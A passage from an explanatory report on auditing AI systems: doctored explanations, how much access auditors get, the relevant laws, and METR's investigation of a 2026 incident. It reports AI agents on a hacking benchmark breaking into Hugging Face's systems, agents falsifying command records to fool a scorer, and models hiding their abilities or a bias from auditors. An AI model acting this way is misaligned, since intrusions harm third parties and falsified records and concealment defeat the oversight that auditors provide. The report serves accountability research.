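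Internal tools can also work less well on damaged models. In a second group of 19 models, a tool called the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A benchmark full of damaged models could therefore underestimate how well either approach works.

Wang, Bau and Wallace then built medical models with more realistic biases, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. When an AI agent audited these models, its success again correlated with the researchers' measures of how realistic each model was. Questioning a model probably exposes a bias more easily when the model's reasoning states it openly. An operator could remove that advantage by training the model not to mention the bias, but an auditor could still detect it by changing the patient's sex and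 comparing the diagnoses.

### Separating the effect of the operator's training

If the auditor has the weights from before and after the operator's training, she can run the same pairs of applications through both versions. A bias that appears only in the later version came from that training. If both versions have the bias but references to it appear only in the earlier version's reasoning, the training changed the explanation and not the decisions. The training data may then show whether the operator intended this, for example if someone has removed references to the bias from the replies it contains.

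The auditor can also train a copy of the model further. In the sandbagging game, this brought out the abilities that models had concealed. But it also improved some honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had concealed its abilities.

### When the auditor has only a polished explanation

An auditor who has only one well-written explanation can check it for factual errors, such as a wrong income. She can't tell whether it gives the real reason, and the fact that it doesn't mention ethnicity is weak evidence that ethnicity played no part.

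Young's averages give a rough idea of how little an auditor learns when a reply doesn't mention a particular factor. Suppose she starts with a 50% estimate that the factor influenced the answer, and assumes that a model never mentions a factor it didn't use. Final replies mentioned an influential hint 28.6% of the time, so an omission there would lower her estimate only to 42%. Full reasoning text mentioned it 87.5% of the time, so an omission there would lower her estimate to 11%. GPT-OSS-120B's replies never mentioned the hint, so an omission in one of them would leave her estimate at 50%.

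Those figures come from tests that put hints in exam questions, using models that nobody had deliberately trained to conceal the hints. If the operator may have edited the text or trained the model to omit the factor, its absence from even the full reasoning may not be evidence that the model ignored it. The auditor should then record the explanation as the operator's unverified claim and ask to submit altered applications. Submitting them requires neither the weights nor any secret reasoning text, and it tests the decisions themselves, whichever of the three causes made the explanation false.

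## How much access auditors get, and the case for and against more

An auditor can submit altered applications only if the operator agrees or the law requires the operator to allow it. Operators usually offer an interface and some documents. Two papers from 2024 give the main arguments about whether this access is enough, and they disagree less than they seem to.

### The argument that queries are not enough

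Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so her results depend on which ones she thinks of. She also can't separate the parts of a system. If a chatbot refuses a request, for example, she can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. An operator who knows her tests can also correct the answers to those tests without fixing the model's flaws.

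Doctored explanations are part of the case for giving auditors more access. Advocates cite the LaundryML experiments as evidence that operators can exploit black-box explanation methods. They argue that an auditor with the model's weights can also use gradient methods and study the concepts the model uses internally.

The argument about gradients is weaker than the others, because doctored weights can falsify gradient attributions too. The weights help the auditor more if she uses them to run experiments.

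A stronger argument for more access is that queries can reveal a fault, but no finite number of them can rule one out without further assumptions. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had said she was conservative or liberal, that would be much better evidence against flattery than a set of harmless replies. Likewise, a credit model whose activations contained no information about ethnicity could not discriminate by it. In practice, proxies such as postcode mean the result would seldom be so clear, and a classifier that finds nothing may just be weak.

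Deeper access also saves work. Some black-box attacks use many queries to estimate gradients that an auditor with the weights could compute exactly. Others are developed on an open model and then tried on the closed one. Fine-tuning on a few examples can bring back abilities that a developer trained a model to hide. Training records can help trace a fault to a decision someone made.

Casper and colleagues also worry that weak audits can give the public false confidence and become standard practice. Companies have argued for less access. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

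### The argument for queries as the minimum

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access, the ability to query the trained model, as the minimum for any meaningful audit. The same training data and procedure can produce models that behave differently, so examining them cannot establish how the finished model treats applicants. An auditor needs access to the trained model for that, and querying is the weakest form of such access.

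Queries have practical advantages too. They reveal little about trade secrets, and the auditor can use them before a system launches or to test situations that have not yet arisen. A standard test works on many types of model, so she doesn't have to redesign it whenever the operator changes the architecture.

The paper compares black-box AI audits with tests of human recruiters, who can misreport their preferences when they know about the test. It describes the AI audit results as "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", but that guarantee fails if the operator swaps models or uses scaffolding. The paper leaves protection against manipulation to future work, so an auditor who suspects a doctored explanation needs more than the paper's minimum access, such as real decisions to compare with the answers she gets.

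*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* accepts that queries are not always enough, because they can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. Around 2017, for example, a Facebook ranking formula gave emotional reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had read the formula might have questioned it much earlier.

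Casper and colleagues accept that white-box access does not guarantee a good audit. Both papers support query access for every auditor and deeper access for some, but they disagree about how much is normally needed. Casper and colleagues want deeper access wherever an audit has to be rigorous, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that access to the whole training pipeline is often unnecessary because auditors can't tailor a large-scale procedure to every system.

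How much deeper access helps depends largely on the question under audit. Goyal and colleagues found that it mattered most for detecting false answers and added little to estimates of a fairness gap. Auditors of explanations usually need to detect false answers.

### Who has to prove what

To decide how much further access is justified, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a statistical test. Let *g*(*f*) measure how far model *f* exceeds a legal limit, so that the model complies when *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. The auditor can start from either of two presumptions:

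$$H_0:\ g(f)\le 0\quad\text{(compliant)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad J_0:\ g(f)>0\quad\text{(not compliant)}$$

She needs enough access to reject the presumption when it is false, at a rate of error she has fixed beforehand.

The choice of presumption matters most when the auditor has little evidence. Suppose a bank's approval rate for men is allowed to exceed its rate for women by at most 5 percentage points, and the auditor has decisions on 200 men and 200 women, with about half of each group approved. The standard error of the gap is 5 points, and she accepts a 5% error rate. If she presumes compliance, she can fail the bank only if the sample gap exceeds about 13 points. If she presumes a violation, the bank passes only if women in the sample are ahead by at least about 3 points. With a sample gap of 8 points in favor of men, the bank passes under the first presumption and fails under the second.

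With 20,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to half a point. A gap above 5.8 points then fails under either presumption, and a gap below 4.2 passes under either.

If the auditor presumes a bank compliant, the bank gains by handing over as little as possible. Requiring it to prove its compliance gives it a reason to hand over more. The same applies to explanations. A bank has little incentive to let anyone test a stated reason that counts as true until disproved, but having to support that reason gives it an incentive to share records, provide a cryptographic proof or let the auditor query the model.

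The rules for New York City's law on hiring tools call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant", but don't specify which presumption the test should try to reject. If the auditor presumes compliance, a fair employer can never supply a significant result, because a test can only reject a presumption, not confirm it.

### What operators stand to lose

Operators' main objection is that access exposes trade secrets. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial model. Even grey-box access carries some of this risk. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can help an outsider work out a language model's size and architecture.

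Explanations can give away the model itself. For a linear model,

$$f(x)=w\cdot x+b\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad\nabla f(x)=w$$

so a single gradient explanation contains every weight, and one output then gives the constant *b*. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, an attacker copied an image classifier to 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. In another, counterfactual explanations let an attacker build a copy that agreed with a model of the Adult data on about 93% of cases after 1,000 queries.

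Explanations can also reveal private information about the people they describe. In one attack, someone queries a service with his own data to learn how SHAP values relate to the inputs. He then obtains another customer's SHAP report and uses it to infer her private details. An operator can't prevent this by limiting queries, because the leak comes from a report that has already left the system.

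Turning explanations off doesn't always help either, since an attacker can sometimes build his own from the model's predictions. Oksuz and colleagues therefore argue that the right measure of the danger is the difference the explanation makes:

$$\Delta=M(\text{with explanation})-M(\text{without explanation})$$

Here *M* is the attack's success, with the attacker's other knowledge and number of queries held fixed. Many of the studies also changed the attack method, so their results don't isolate this difference.

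These attacks are a better argument against giving rich explanations to the public than against giving them to an auditor. An anonymous customer can disappear with a copied model, but an auditor is bound by a contract and has a reputation to lose. Still, a bank with a simple credit model should assume that an auditor who receives gradients can reconstruct the model, so the bank has to rely on the contract for protection.

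Operators also worry about security. An evaluator might misuse a model that lacks safety training, or leak a weakness in a model's filters. An evaluator who works for several companies might carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, because developers regularly recruit researchers from competitors. Financial auditors handle similar secrets under confidentiality clauses and rules on conflicts of interest. Charnock and colleagues also suggest temporary accounts, logs of every action, and access limited to what each person's task requires.

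These safeguards also take staff time, which is probably a more serious objection for a small lender than for a large AI company. Casper and colleagues suggest a less respectable reason for refusing access: a thorough audit might expose poor performance or careless management and lead to legal liability.

### Access without handing over the model

A structured interface lets the auditor run her own procedures on the operator's servers without copying the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, because it permits the same tests as full access. In one version, she develops her tests on a mock model and mock data, and the operator then runs them on the real ones. It is hard to decide what the interface may return. A few weights may be harmless, but the products of weights and activations could be enough to reconstruct the model, so Casper and colleagues want a process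 for settling disputes over particular requests.

Alternatively, the auditor can work in a secure room on the operator's premises. The precedent is nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Companies negotiating a merger already use isolated "clean rooms" to examine confidential documents. They staff these rooms with "clean teams" of people who take no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest.

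| Arrangement | Tests it permits | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Incoherent pairs, LIME, SHAP and CAD-Detect | That applicants get answers from the same model |
| Structured interface | Also gradients, ablations, fine-tuning and searches for triggers | That the servers run the right model and report the results honestly |
| Secure room on site | Every white-box test, on files she handles herself | That the files are those of the production model |
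| Clean room for documents | Reading code, training data, logs and records of decisions | That the records are complete and genuine |

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that the environment should stop the operator from watching the tests and preparing for them. Secure hardware is not ready for the largest models. One trial involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute covered only small systems not in production.

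### Two scales proposed in January 2026

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for outside tests of dangerous capabilities:

- **AL1** gives evaluators queries, the model's reasoning text, versions without safety training, the system prompt and the ability to switch filters off.
- **AL2** adds log-probabilities, fine-tuning and control over how the model samples its words.
- **AL3** adds activations, gradients and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

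Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within reach for leading companies. With AL2, an auditor of explanations could measure how far a change in religion shifts the probability of approval, but she couldn't disable part of the network or look for doctored training records. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had received white-box access to a closed model.

Auditors are also limited by time. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, which is usually too short to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But if evaluators have longer, the developer may change the model before release, and the results would then apply to a version that nobody uses.

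Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they can give, not just by how much access the auditors get. Their assurance levels cover a whole company, because a favourable audit of one product can miss a riskier internal model, and a new system prompt or filter can change how an audited model behaves.

| Level | Main access | What it can't detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
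| AAL-1 | Queries, reasoning text, raw scores and a few internal documents | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud, or problems outside the samples | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models, training data and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
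| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They did not consider the two higher levels feasible yet, but estimated that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon.

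A doctored explanation is intentional deception, so the levels recommended now are the least suited to finding it, though AAL-2 includes one of the most useful checks, a statistical comparison of the audited model with the deployed one. The costs reflect audits of companies with many huge models, and a bank could let an auditor examine a single credit model at AAL-3 depth for far less.

The scale may understate what an auditor can do with queries alone, because an incoherent pair of explanations proves doctoring no matter what the operator has tried to conceal. Only an auditor who finds no such pair needs deeper access before she can conclude much.

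If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. That would shift part of the burden of proof to the company without a new law.

### What laws and commitments provide

The EU's AI Act contains the strongest access powers, but gives them to public authorities. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to help, and request access through an interface or other technical means. For high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, Article 74 entitles national authorities to the documentation and datasets. They can demand source code only when they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. The Act's duties take effect in stages.

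Companies that make general-purpose models can also sign the EU's code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues read this as requiring at least AL1, with 20 business days for most evaluations. They acknowledge that the code can be read in other ways.

The Digital Services Act gives regulators and approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms (Article 40). The platforms' annual auditors are entitled to access relevant data and premises and to have their questions answered (Article 37), and the Commission can order access to databases and algorithms (Article 72). Data that a platform supplies through its own interface still needs checking, as the mismatch between TikTok's official and public interfaces showed.

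New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity, normally from historical data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, and that employers can leave out some historical data if they disclose the choice. These omissions could bias the sample. An audit of selection rates also doesn't test whether the reasons given to a rejected candidate are true.

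California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't give outside auditors a right to inspect models. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters (December 2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, but hiring auditors does not settle what they may see.

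| Rule | Who gets access | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission and its experts | The model itself and its source code, on request |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | Raw datasets and documents, with source code as a last resort |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators | An interface and selected information at the minimum, on Charnock and colleagues' reading |
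| Digital Services Act | Regulators, auditors and approved researchers | Raw data, with algorithms open to the Commission |
| Local Law 144 | An independent auditor | Historical or test data, with no guaranteed queries |
| SB 53 | The state and the public | Reports only |
| White House accord | Auditors the companies hire | Depends on the terms each auditor gets |

None of the three American measures would help an auditor who wanted to query a bank's credit model. She would need the bank's consent or the powers of a financial regulator.

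### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so an audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered it.

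*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes the access OpenAI gave to three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits, and answered seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour. They could interview staff and request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

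The researchers received unusually detailed records, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. From these they could reconstruct how about 1,200 agents had found one another and how 700 of them joined the attack.

The auditors also depended on OpenAI's choice of records. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they questioned how OpenAI had built the dataset, the company supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. The additional records changed the findings. For example, METR had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

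Even complete transcripts could mislead, because in at least 96 of them agents had tried to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer by falsifying the record of what a command did. The cases METR noticed were small, obvious tests, and it could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor who relies on logs therefore has to consider whether the system under investigation could have altered them.

The researchers could not query the main model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. One of the seven questions was whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour, and many of the agents involved had received impossible tasks. The most direct test would have been to give the same model solvable versions of those tasks and compare its behaviour. Instead, the researchers had to rely on transcripts and on what the agents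 wrote about their own reasons.

In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) says the agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not check its claims.

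OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it gave the researchers free use of its models, and they used about $400,000 worth of credits to analyse the transcripts. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used for the analysis, had accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the incident.

METR reports that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its text notes otherwise. It stands by its findings, but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about future invitations. According to Goyal and colleagues, the breach did not have to be reported under SB 53, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's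 behaviour outside an evaluation.
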